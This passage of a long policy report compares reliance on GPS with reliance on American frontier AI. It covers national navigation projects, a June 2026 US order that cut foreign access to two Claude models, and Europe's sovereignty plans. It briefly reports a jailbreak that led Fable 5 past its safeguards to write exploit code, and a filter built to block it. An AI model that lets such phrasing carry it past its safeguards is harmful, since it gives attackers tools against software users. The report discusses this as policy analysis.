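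Independent experts put the cost of a British system at £3 billion to £5 billion, according to Forces News' *Britain Looks To Its Own GPS After EU Blocks Access To Galileo*. The government ended the project in September 2020, after about two years of planning. The UK government's *Government to explore new ways of delivering 'sat nav' for the UK* said more work was needed to find an option that gave value for money, and admitted that Britain was "entirely dependent on foreign systems". Brammer (2026), in *Prioritizing PNT*, a briefing by the official who leads Britain's positioning programme, attributed the cancellation to cost and scope.

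Britain now spends its money on limiting the damage when satellite navigation fails. Brammer reported that 97% of its critical infrastructure depended on satellite navigation and that 90% of users relied on GPS. His office plans for the possibility that satellite navigation could be unavailable for at least 30 days. It found that losing the time signal would hurt infrastructure more than losing position data, and that ground-based clocks and radio transmitters can replace the time signal fairly cheaply. The government has approved more than £450 million for 2025 to 2030, including work on eLoran, a modern version of the Loran radio beacons, whose signals are much stronger than those from satellites.

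The sums explain why this is attractive. Britain's 2026 Space Strategy, as excerpted in the RNT Foundation's *New UK Space Strategy has lots on Resilient PNT* (2026), estimates that one day without satellite navigation would cost £1.4 billion:

£450 million ÷ £1,400 million per day ≈ 0.32 days, or about 8 hours

The backup would not prevent every loss, so it would need to cover an outage longer than eight hours to pay for itself. It would still cost a small fraction of the price of a British constellation, and it would work during jamming, which a British constellation might not.

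Brammer's list of rejected options includes any further conventional satellite navigation system and parts covered by ITAR, the American export rules for military technology. Britain accepts American satellites but apparently does not want its backup to need American permission too.

### South Korea, Australia and Canada

South Korea is an American ally whose ships and aircraft regularly face GPS jamming from North Korea. In 2021 its government approved the Korean Positioning System, which is planned to have eight satellites by 2035 and cost about 3.7 trillion won (roughly $3 billion). The government wants a dependable signal if foreign ones fail, and better accuracy for uses such as self-driving cars. The United States endorsed the plan that year, and the two governments agreed to make the system compatible with GPS. The original schedule put the first launch in 2027, so the system is still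 unproven.

South Korea's satellites will do little against North Korean jammers, which can drown out their signals too. South Korea is therefore also working on eLoran, and Brammer calls the country a key partner for Britain.

Australia chose to correct existing satellite signals instead of launching its own navigation satellites. In 2022 it signed a contract worth about A$1.2 billion over nearly two decades for SouthPAN, which it runs with New Zealand. The system makes GPS and Galileo more accurate over both countries, including at farms and mines far from any mobile network. Canada hosts reference stations for the American correction system and agreed to supply search-and-rescue equipment for future GPS satellites. Neither Australia nor Canada seems to have seriously considered building its own constellation. Both were among the allies that joined the GPS programme in 1978, and their armed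 forces can use its restricted signal.

### Why these countries built less

| Country | Choice | Cost | Main stated reason | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Regional system of seven satellites | 260 billion yen (2011 estimate) | Better coverage and a backup to GPS | Six at most |
| India | Regional system of seven satellites | 32.6 billion rupees by 2014 | Independent service | Three working, a fourth launched |
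| South Korea | Regional system of eight satellites | About 3.7 trillion won | Dependable signal and accuracy | In development |
| Britain | Global system, dropped in 2020 | £3–5 billion (estimate) | Poor value for money | Building ground backups |
| Australia | Corrections, with New Zealand | About A$1.2 billion | Accuracy | Relies on GPS and Galileo |
| Canada | Part of the American correction system | Small | No formal decision against building | Relies mainly on GPS |

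The United States made the same free offer to all six countries, so the offer cannot explain why they chose differently. Alliances do not explain it either, because Japan and South Korea are US allies just as Australia and Canada are. But Japan and South Korea have hostile neighbours close by and large electronics industries whose firms would like the work. With so few countries, it is hard to tell which of these two differences mattered more.

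Cost clearly mattered to Britain. Technical capacity mattered most in India, which could launch its own satellites but struggled to keep them working. Japan never planned a global system, though neither cost nor technical capacity would have ruled one out, since it had rockets, satellite factories and a bigger economy than Britain.

Free GPS probably did lead several capable countries to build less than they otherwise would have, though some still built regional systems. A regional system is enough only if somebody else covers the rest of the world. Japanese airliners and container ships need positions in the Atlantic too, and GPS provides them for free. Without it, Japan would have needed a global system or a share in one.

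The later decisions are also weaker evidence about relying on GPS alone. When Britain gave up its system in 2020, anyone with an ordinary phone could already use free open signals from four governments. In the earlier build-or-rely calculation, the first rivals made later ones less necessary by lowering the chance of losing the service, since the United States, Russia, China and the EU would all have to withdraw their signals.

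### What private companies sell instead

No company has built a full global rival to GPS. The private sector was reluctant to finance QZSS, which SpaceNews compared with the failure of Galileo's private financing. Pace and colleagues would have expected both outcomes.

Companies have done better selling what the free signals lack. Trimble, Hexagon and John Deere sell surveyors, builders and farmers corrections that make positions accurate to a few centimetres, and they don't need their own navigation satellites to do it. Even this business faces free competition, because governments keep improving what they give away. Japan now broadcasts free corrections that make positions accurate to about 10 centimetres across much of the eastern hemisphere.

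Other companies are trying low orbits. Xona Space Systems, a Californian start-up, plans a constellation of roughly 250 small satellites and launched its first full-scale one in 2025. A signal spreads out less over a shorter distance, so with the same transmitter a satellite 1,000 km overhead reaches the ground

(20,200 ÷ 1,000)² ≈ 400 times

as strongly as a GPS satellite does, which makes it harder to jam. The drawback is coverage. At that height a satellite is above the horizon for only about 7% of the Earth's surface, compared with 38% for GPS. Keeping an average of four in view takes

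4 ÷ 0.068 ≈ 59 satellites

and reliable coverage takes several times as many, because the satellites bunch up in some places and buildings hide others.

These low-orbit systems may not be real substitutes yet. Brammer's office found that every low-orbit option it examined still relied on an existing navigation system, which his briefing attributes to the need for orbit data and timing. If GPS and its rivals stopped, such a service would eventually degrade too. A private investor can save a lot of money by using the free signals, as the company in Pace and colleagues' study did when it chose GPS for timekeeping.

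### Four systems in one receiver

Users gained more from the rivals than Washington's advisers expected in the 1990s. The EU Agency for the Space Programme estimated in 2024 that people were using about 5.6 billion satellite navigation devices and that the market was worth roughly €260 billion a year. The White House had valued the GPS market at $8 billion in 2000. The definitions differ, and the European figure includes much revenue from services built on the signals, but the growth is very large either way. Most new phones can use all four global systems, usually through a single chip.

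A rough calculation shows why this helps. Taking the same 38% for every satellite, an average user under an open sky has this many in view:

GPS alone: 0.38 × 32 ≈ 12

All four systems: 0.38 × (32 + 24 + 28 + 24) ≈ 41

The last 24 are BeiDou's satellites in medium orbits and exclude its regional ones. Suppose tall buildings hide three-quarters of the satellites that would otherwise be in view. A receiver would then see about ten satellites if it used all four systems, but only about three with GPS alone, one too few to work out its position.

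A receiver that combines the systems may need a few more satellites, because each system keeps its own time. The differences between their clocks add as many as three unknowns to the receiver's equations, which raises the minimum from four satellites to seven at most. The operators also broadcast estimates of these differences, which can reduce that number.

The extra systems also protect users if one system fails, as phone users found when Galileo failed for a week in 2019. They protect much less against jamming, partly because several of the signals share the same frequencies. Many older clocks in telephone and power networks use only GPS, so their owners gain nothing from the other three systems until they replace the clocks.

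### Governments push their own systems

A rival signal is of little use to its owner if receivers can't pick it up. Russia and China addressed this with purchasing rules and mandates, and other governments have taken similar steps. In 2022 India told phone makers to support NavIC in every new model from January 2023. The companies objected to the cost and the government softened the deadline, but popular models from Apple, Xiaomi and others now support NavIC.

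The European Union requires new car models to be able to use Galileo for automatic emergency calls, and since 2022 it has required new smartphones to use Galileo to locate emergency callers. The rules also allow GPS, but they guarantee Galileo a market at little cost, because manufacturers had mostly added it already.

The United States has been protective too. Its communications regulator did not authorise ordinary American devices to use Galileo's signals until 2018, when it approved two of Galileo's three frequency bands. It gave no similar approval for GLONASS or BeiDou. China is promoting BeiDou abroad. Michael Shin, a geographer at the University of California, told Chen that Beijing could encourage the system's use in aviation and shipping safety, and in developing countries less aligned with the West.

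### What Washington can still deny

SpaceNews reported that American officials used to call shutting down GPS inconceivable, except for local jamming during a war. The rival systems have made a shutdown both less useful and less likely. If the United States switched off or degraded the open GPS signal today, an enemy with a cheap phone could still use BeiDou, GLONASS and Galileo, while American airlines and banks with older receivers would suffer.

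Local jamming still works, but it has become more complicated. The open signals of GPS and Galileo and the newest open BeiDou signal all share a centre at 1,575.4 MHz, so one jammer can block them together without disabling M-code. GLONASS sits higher, at about 1,598 to 1,606 MHz, and needs separate jamming. BeiDou's older open signal is more awkward:

BeiDou B1I: 1,561.1 ± 2.0 MHz, or about 1,559.1 to 1,563.1 MHz

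Lower M-code band: 1,565.2 ± 5.1 MHz, or about 1,560.1 to 1,570.3 MHz

This BeiDou signal overlaps the lower M-code band by about 3 MHz, so American forces that jam it also jam nearly a third of their own lower band. They could still use the upper band, and M-code has a second frequency, so the overlap is more an inconvenience than a barrier. Europe agreed with the United States in 2004 to keep Galileo's signals separate from M-code, but China has no such agreement.

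Jamming also works only within range of the transmitter. Washington can deny navigation on a battlefield, but it can no longer put much pressure on a distant government by threatening its access to GPS if that government's airports and power grid can use another system. It keeps more influence over allies whose aircraft and missiles depend on the restricted GPS signal. Their phones can switch to Galileo instantly, but changing the receiver in a guided missile takes years and may need American approval.

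## The June 2026 cut-off of two Claude models and how other countries responded

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic, a leading American AI company, to stop all foreigners from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that night. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. This is the closest AI equivalent so far to a withdrawal of GPS, and unlike the GPS cut-offs alleged in China, it is documented.

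Both were frontier models, among the most capable of their time, and they shared the same underlying model. Anthropic had released them three days earlier. It offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse, and limited Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that used it to find and fix security flaws in software. Customers sent requests over the internet to computers running the models for Anthropic, and never received copies themselves. The company could therefore stop the service at any time, and its government could order it to.

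### The order and its legal basis

In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company needed a licence before providing the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public consultation. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein writes that Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but that the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

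American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore covered foreign residents and Anthropic's foreign employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explained that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too. Its less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026).

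The legal basis was plausible but shaky. A model's weights, the numbers that make it up, are a technology that can be exported, but Anthropic's customers only saw the model's answers. The Harvard Law Review points out that Commerce's rules do not count "potential access" to a technology as releasing it, and have treated cloud computing as a service outside export control. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the controls already covered it. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had told a House committee that no other agencies reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. These questions were still unsettled when the order was withdrawn.

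### A disputed reason

Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restriction was necessary, but he cited laws that allow controls on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one.

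Rozenshtein gives the government's case as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described it. In this account, the order was a last resort because the jailbreak could turn Fable 5 into a working cyber weapon and Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the flaws minor. In its tests, every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the order could not have kept this particular ability from an adversary. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. But the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, quoted a security researcher who had reviewed the findings and also saw only the kind of questions that ordinary defenders would ask.

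In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government had acted without a transparent process set out in law, and that the same standard, if applied to every company, would stop nearly all new frontier models. Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block a dangerous model.

An earlier dispute between Washington and Anthropic makes the motive for the cut-off harder to judge. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Commerce Department imposed no similar licence requirement on OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. Foreign users may therefore have lost access because of the dispute. But Chatham House's *The US government’s latest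 U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that OpenAI also limited its next models, the GPT-5.6 series, to a small group of partners at first, reportedly at the government's request, which suggests a wider worry about cyber attacks.

To get the order lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised the US government earlier access to new models, staff to help test them and a share of its computing power. It made no comparable promise to foreign customers that the service would continue.

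### What happened to allies

The order made no exception for allies. The British government's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but its staff were now among the foreigners Anthropic could not serve without a licence.

The European Union had just negotiated access to Mythos 5 for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. It lost that access within days. More than 100 American and allied security experts then signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions, arguing that they weakened everyone's defences.

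The US government restored access for American organisations first. In a 26 June letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of organisations. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) adds that the exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Chatham House says every organisation on the list was American. A French engineer at a listed company could therefore use Mythos 5 while the EU's cybersecurity agency could not.

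The letter of 30 June ended the licence requirement for both models, but Anthropic was still choosing who could use Mythos 5 and coordinating with Washington about partners abroad. The EU did not get access until September, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026), about ten weeks after the general public got Fable 5 back. Since a licence was no longer required, the delay may have come from Anthropic's caution, informal consultation with Washington or slow arrangements in Brussels.

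Allied governments could have objected in person at the G7 summit in France in mid-June, where they met Trump and the heads of the AI companies. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, they did not discuss the order and reached no firm conclusion. Chatham House reports that there was talk at the summit of a "trusted partners" scheme, which would give selected countries access to the most capable models. Such a scheme could spare allies another sudden cut-off, but only while Washington trusted them.

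### What politicians said

Many European politicians immediately called for sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can run without another government's permission. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, collected their statements four days after the order. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not keep building on technology that a foreign government could switch off overnight. Her German colleague Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

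Al Carns, a British member of parliament, correctly said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. But the model was three days old, so few of them could have depended on it yet. The same order after a year of use would have done far more damage.

On 17 June, France and Germany called for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris (Euronews, *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech*, 2026). Austria instead urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic in Europe (Stanciuc, *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*, 2026). Moving the company there might not have helped much, because Lutnick's letter also covered re-exports, meaning transfers from one foreign country to another.

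### Which plans were already under way

Most of the larger European projects that look like a response to the order began before it. The European Commission presented its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before the order. One of the package's aims was to keep any supplier from holding a "kill switch" over sensitive public services, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*.

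The largest computing project also grew out of an older plan. On 30 July the Commission invited bids to build seven "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the Commission had earlier planned up to five, and raised the number because of strong interest from member states and industry. The cut-off may have added to that interest, but it could explain at most the two extra sites, and the invitation to bid does not yet commit anyone to building them.

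The newest project is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory that seven countries and the Commission launched on 2 December. In February, *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described plans for what seems to be the same laboratory, whose funding, location and leadership were then undecided. *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), a press release from the French president's office, reports initial funding of more than €1 billion, including €800 million from private partners over five years. EFAI is the plan most likely to have been helped by the cut-off, though nobody can tell whether it would have been funded anyway.

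| Project | Earlier step | Later step | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technological Sovereignty Package | Commission proposal, 3 June 2026 | Main AI law still to be negotiated in July | Target of €422 billion over ten years, financing unsettled |
| AI gigafactories | Plan for up to five | Call for seven, 30 July | Up to €10 billion public; at least €20 billion private expected |
| EFAI | Plans reported in February | Launch on 2 December; work to start in spring 2027 | More than €1 billion to start |
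| Frontier AI Grand Challenge | EU competition opened on 13 February | Commission chose the EUROPA consortium | Funding for one model |
| Next Frontier AI Challenge | German competition, first applications due in January | Support for ten teams from July; up to three winners in 2028 | €125 million |

The two competitions aim to produce AI models. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced the first. The Commission says the winner, EUROPA, will build an open model in all 24 official EU languages. The model is to have more than 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, runs the second and hopes to produce three companies that can grow to frontier level.

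EFAI is modest by the standards of frontier AI. Its member countries plan to supply 100 million hours a year on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. A year has 8,760 hours, so this comes to

100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11,400 chips running without a break

EFAI's private partners have promised an average of €160 million a year over five years. Mistral, the French company that is Europe's leading model developer, was reportedly trying to raise $3.5 billion in a single round in June, nearly four times that five-year total. EFAI also plans to look beyond today's language models, so it may not try to copy Fable 5. One of its founding partners is AMD, an American chip company, so some dependence on American companies remains.

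The headline sums should be read with similar care. Open Future's *From Frameworks to Factories* (2026) found that the EU has no consistent way of labelling its AI spending, which makes official claims hard to check. Tech Policy Press' *Private Investors Are Steering Europe's AI Race* found that a quarter of the €200 billion the Commission announced in February 2025 was public money from programmes the EU had legislated long before, and the rest was private pledges. The €422 billion in the sovereignty package is likewise an investment target, with no agreed source of money. On 2 December eight European groups, including Mistral, Airbus and BMW, also pledged to speed up AI development. Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026) reported that their projects could generate up to €150 billion a year, which is a hoped-for benefit rather than planned spending.

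In Britain, BAE Systems, Babcock, Thales UK and other companies announced that they would design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". RUSI mentions the project alongside the cut-off but does not say that the cut-off prompted it. India had already joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chips and AI, in February, and the Indian company Sarvam was developing its own models before the cut-off.

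France's domestic intelligence agency did announce in June that it would replace the American data-analysis company Palantir with a French one, ChapsVision, and its German counterpart made a similar switch. But an intelligence agency is unlikely to choose a new data system in a few days, and neither agency was replacing a frontier model.

RUSI also expected the order to push more countries towards open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can download and run. Washington cannot switch off copies already running on other people's computers. But RUSI's examples were under way before June, so they are not evidence that the cut-off accelerated this trend. They include Latin America's Latam-GPT and a Singaporean programme built on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

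Less than six months had passed by early December, too little time to tell whether the order will lead to a rival to the American models. EFAI had yet to open, and the German competition will not choose its winners until 2028. For the same reason, the lack of a European Fable 5 does not show that governments will settle for access to American models. It is also too early to separate the effect of the order from that of the tariffs, the American demand for Greenland and the other disputes that had already damaged European trust. The evidence will be firmer once governments have to sign contracts and renew budgets after the shock has faded.

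### Building a model or spreading the risk

The R Street Institute sees the episode as proof that depending on American AI is a strategic liability. Washington had shown that it could withdraw a model worldwide within hours, without publishing its reasons, and a later administration could do it again. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europeans had always known about their dependence "but never really felt" it. The order's reversal after 18 days doesn't weaken this argument much, since nobody outside Washington could have known on 12 June how long the order would last.

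The cut-off does not mean that Europe should build a frontier model. Ginis, Algaba and Verbeken, three professors at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, call building a competitive one "simply impossible". Companies with the best models attract the best researchers and use those models to develop the next ones, so their lead grows. Training also requires scarce advanced chips, and a government that keeps its best models for Americans is very unlikely to let foreigners buy the chips needed to match them.

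"Impossible" is probably too strong. The German Marshall Fund cites reports that Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does, and China has faced tighter limits on chips than Europe. But Europe is far behind. The analysts Kevin Allison and Venesa Rugova report in Respublica's *Fable Follies Sharpen Europe’s Sovereignty Conundrum* that the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, China 35, and European laboratories only a handful. Europe has just under 5% of the world's large GPU clusters, compared with about 74% in the United States, and its companies pay roughly twice as much for electricity.

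Allison and Rugova would rather European companies use several models at once. A program sends each task to a suitable model and switches to another if one becomes unavailable. Companies first did this to save money. In a 2024 study at the University of California, Berkeley, sending easier questions to a cheaper model cut costs by more than 85% on general tasks, with a performance gap of 5%. In Paris, while Fable 5 was offline, Siemens, Renault and Orange were already discussing a mix of American, Chinese and European models.

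How much this helps depends on why a model disappears. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each American supplier has a 5% chance a year of receiving an order like Anthropic's, independently of the others, and that there is a 2% chance that Washington cuts foreigners off from all American models. A customer with one supplier loses access with a probability of

1 − 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 6.9%

With two American suppliers, the chance of losing both is

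0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05² ≈ 2.2%

Adding a third American supplier barely reduces the risk further, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from a general ban. Only a model that Washington cannot restrict would reduce that risk. The June order cut off only two Claude models, so a European company that could switch to GPT-5.5 or even Claude Opus 4.8 would have kept working.

Spreading the risk helps less for the people who most needed Mythos 5. Mistral's models trail furthest in advanced reasoning and long autonomous tasks, the skills needed to find hidden security flaws, and European agencies are unlikely to trust Chinese models with sensitive work. The Commission's proposed law could make this worse by requiring the most sensitive public systems to run entirely on European technology. As Allison and Rugova point out, those systems could end up with the weakest cyber defences.

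Ginis and colleagues want Europe to bargain for guaranteed access instead, with American models running on computers in Europe and emergency rules that do not suddenly exclude allies. Europe has some leverage because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. But if Washington broke such an agreement, European users would lose their models the same day, while stopping ASML's exports would hurt chipmakers over months and years.

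## How far the GPS case carries over to advanced AI

If one country's AI project were clearly ahead of the rest and offered its models to the world free or very cheaply, would other countries stop building their own? Porteous and Kaplan compare AI with GPS, but they ask how a government should restrict a powerful new technology, not whether free access would discourage rivals.

In their account, Selective Availability was a useful stopgap but could not last, because users learned to correct the predictable errors it added. Encryption, which kept unauthorised users off the military signal altogether, held up much better. They see a weakness like Selective Availability's in the safeguards on AI models. Anthropic's Fable, for example, passes some questions about hacking or biology to a less capable model, but the stronger model behind the filter keeps its abilities.

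In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government for tools to slow AI development. Porteous and Kaplan think worldwide limits may be useful for a while, as Selective Availability was, but they expect targeted denial to last longer. Providers would check who their customers are, monitor their use of the models and refuse to serve particular customers.

The parallel with AI safeguards is loose. Differential correction relied on a reference station at a known position, but someone who gets a weaker model's answer has no such reference for what the stronger model would have written. To reach the stronger model, they have to get past the filter, which the provider can then repair, as Anthropic did in June. Targeted denial spares most users, as local jamming does, but it also gives a government that expects to be the target a reason to build its own system,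 a drawback that Porteous and Kaplan do not discuss.

Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) forecasts that American companies will sell different countries different versions of the same model. The United States would keep the best version, and allies would get one that is delayed, limited or monitored. American arms exports sometimes work this way, but a fighter aircraft hardly changes after delivery, while a provider can alter or withdraw a model it hosts at any time. According to the essay, allies will accept this arrangement only while American models are far enough ahead to be worth having and the terms are reliable.

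GPS has an open signal and a restricted one, and Russia, China and the European Union each built both kinds for themselves. If AI follows the same pattern, withholding the best version would leave other governments without the version they most want.

The US government is promoting exports of American AI, which it now officially calls "Super Intelligence", or SI. Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that by November the government had chosen 33 groups of companies for its export programme and promised them priority in export reviews. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes a new office meant to be the main gateway for these exports. Because the programme sells AI, it is a less generous offer than free GPS. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue that Washington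 should use the programme as a tool of foreign policy and not just to approve deals that companies would have made anyway. This matters here because deals that would have happened anyway are unlikely to dissuade foreign governments from building their own AI.

### Where AI differs from a satellite signal

| | GPS | Advanced AI in late 2026 | Effect on deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving one more user | Costs nothing | Takes chips and electricity | Weaker |
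| Refusing one user | Impossible on the open signal | Easy on a hosted model | Weaker for distrusted countries |
| Owner | The US government | Competing companies | Mixed |
| Essential equipment for a rival | Satellites and rockets from several countries | Advanced chips, largely under American control | Stronger |
| Pace of improvement | Slow | New models every few months | Mixed |
| Time to catch up | Decades | Months for the best followers | Weaker |
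| Help to a rival builder | Almost none | Answers can help train a rival model | Weaker |

The United States could offer GPS to everybody because an extra user cost it nothing, but every request to a hosted AI model requires additional computing. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July because demand had exceeded its computing capacity.

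Prices give a rough idea of what free access would cost. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, lists Moonshot's price for its next model as $2 per million tokens that the model reads and $10 per million that it writes, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Suppose a person has the model read 20,000 tokens and write 5,000 every day:

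0.02 × $2 + 0.005 × $10 = $0.09 a day ≈ $33 a year

For a billion people, that comes to about $33 billion a year, compared with about $500 million a year to run GPS in 2000. The computing may cost less than the price charged for it, but people who run AI agents all day would use far more tokens. A leading project would probably have to ration free access or offer a weaker model, and either would leave rivals with customers willing to pay.

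Refusing service is also much easier with hosted AI than with GPS. Nobody can tell who is receiving the open GPS signal, but a company that hosts a model handles every request and can turn away one customer or one country. This makes a threat to cut off an adversary more believable, because everyone else can keep their access. The same ability could reassure trusted allies, because Washington could spare them. In June, however, Anthropic had to switch the models off for everyone.

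A host may also be able to see what its customers ask. A GPS receiver sends nothing, so an army can use the open signal without telling the Pentagon where it is. A defence ministry that planned an operation with a model hosted by an American company would be sending its plans to that company.

Ownership matters as well. The US government owns GPS, but its money gives it little hold over AI companies. According to Chicago Policy Review, American AI companies attracted nearly $286 billion of private investment in 2025, while the Pentagon awarded four of them contracts worth up to $200 million each:

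4 × $0.2 billion ÷ $286 billion ≈ 0.3%

Washington's influence over foreign access to advanced AI comes mainly from its legal powers, such as export licences. AI companies need revenue from foreign customers to fund their next models, so they have a strong reason to keep serving those customers. But a company can raise its prices, drop a product or go bankrupt. A foreign user therefore depends on both a company and a government, but can choose among several companies.

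Building a rival is harder for advanced AI than for GPS in one respect. Europe could launch Galileo satellites on Russian rockets, but training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and the United States restricts who can buy them. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended these controls to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries.

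The same rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies there if they meet reporting requirements. A Singaporean company may therefore need a licence for chips that an American competitor in Singapore can import without one. The bureau also says in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that it wants the whole world to adopt American technology. Chip controls help to deter rival programmes by making them more expensive, but other governments also see from them how much they depend on Washington, which gives them more reason to build their own.

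### A gap of months

The Pentagon declared the open GPS service ready in December 1993, and Galileo began its first services 23 years later, in December 2016. The best open-weight AI models, by contrast, are months behind the best closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out.

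The gap is wider in cybersecurity, the skill that worried Washington in June. Epoch AI, a research group, put it at six to seven months in October in *Open-weight models*, its running list of findings. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models of all kinds have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and by as much as 14 months.

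These measurements cover only models that the public can use. Leading companies also have stronger models they have not released, so their real lead is probably longer.

A short gap between the leading AI models and those anyone can download limits what a country loses in a cut-off. A GPS receiver that loses its signal has no fallback unless it can use another system. A company that loses Claude can run a downloaded copy of Moonshot's Kimi on its own computers, which is about three months behind in general ability and six or more in cybersecurity. This option reduces L, the damage from a cut-off in the build-or-rely calculation, so it weakens both the leader's power over its users and their reason to build their own models. But the downloaded copy doesn't improve, and the company has no say over whether Moonshot will publish the next one.

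It also limits how far a leader can hold back its exports. If American companies delayed giving allies their best models by more than three months, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is free to download, would be at least as good as the export version on Raschka's index. Some ministries would refuse to use a Chinese model, but if the delay reached six months, Ergo would match the export version too.

AI's rapid improvement favours the leader in one way. GPS changed slowly enough that Europe could spend two decades on Galileo and still end up with a competitive system. If an AI project took even two years to produce its first model, that model would be badly out of date at launch. A successful project would have to start paying for the next model almost immediately. A country may be able to afford one frontier model but not a new one every few months.

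### Answers as training material

An AI model's answers can help a rival build its own model, whereas a GPS signal does not help anyone make an atomic clock or a rocket. In a process called distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones.

An experiment in *The Distillation Game* (2026) shows how much a weak model can gain from training on stronger models' worked solutions. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, initially solved 0.76% of a set of school mathematics problems. Training on questions and their final answers raised this to 3.43%, while training on worked solutions by GPT, Claude and Gemini models raised it to between 52% and 55%. The worked solutions helped much less on a harder set of problems, where the model reached 12% to 16%, compared with 11% after training on final answers alone.

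In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six named Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. The agencies say this distillation is the core of the companies' strategy and saves them a great deal of time and money.

Some of the details call for caution. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train its R1 and V3 models, although DeepSeek first released R1 months before GPT-5 came out. They also say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But Fable 5 was available to the public for only about 19 days before Moonshot unveiled K3 on 17 July:

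3 days in June + 16 days in July = 19 days

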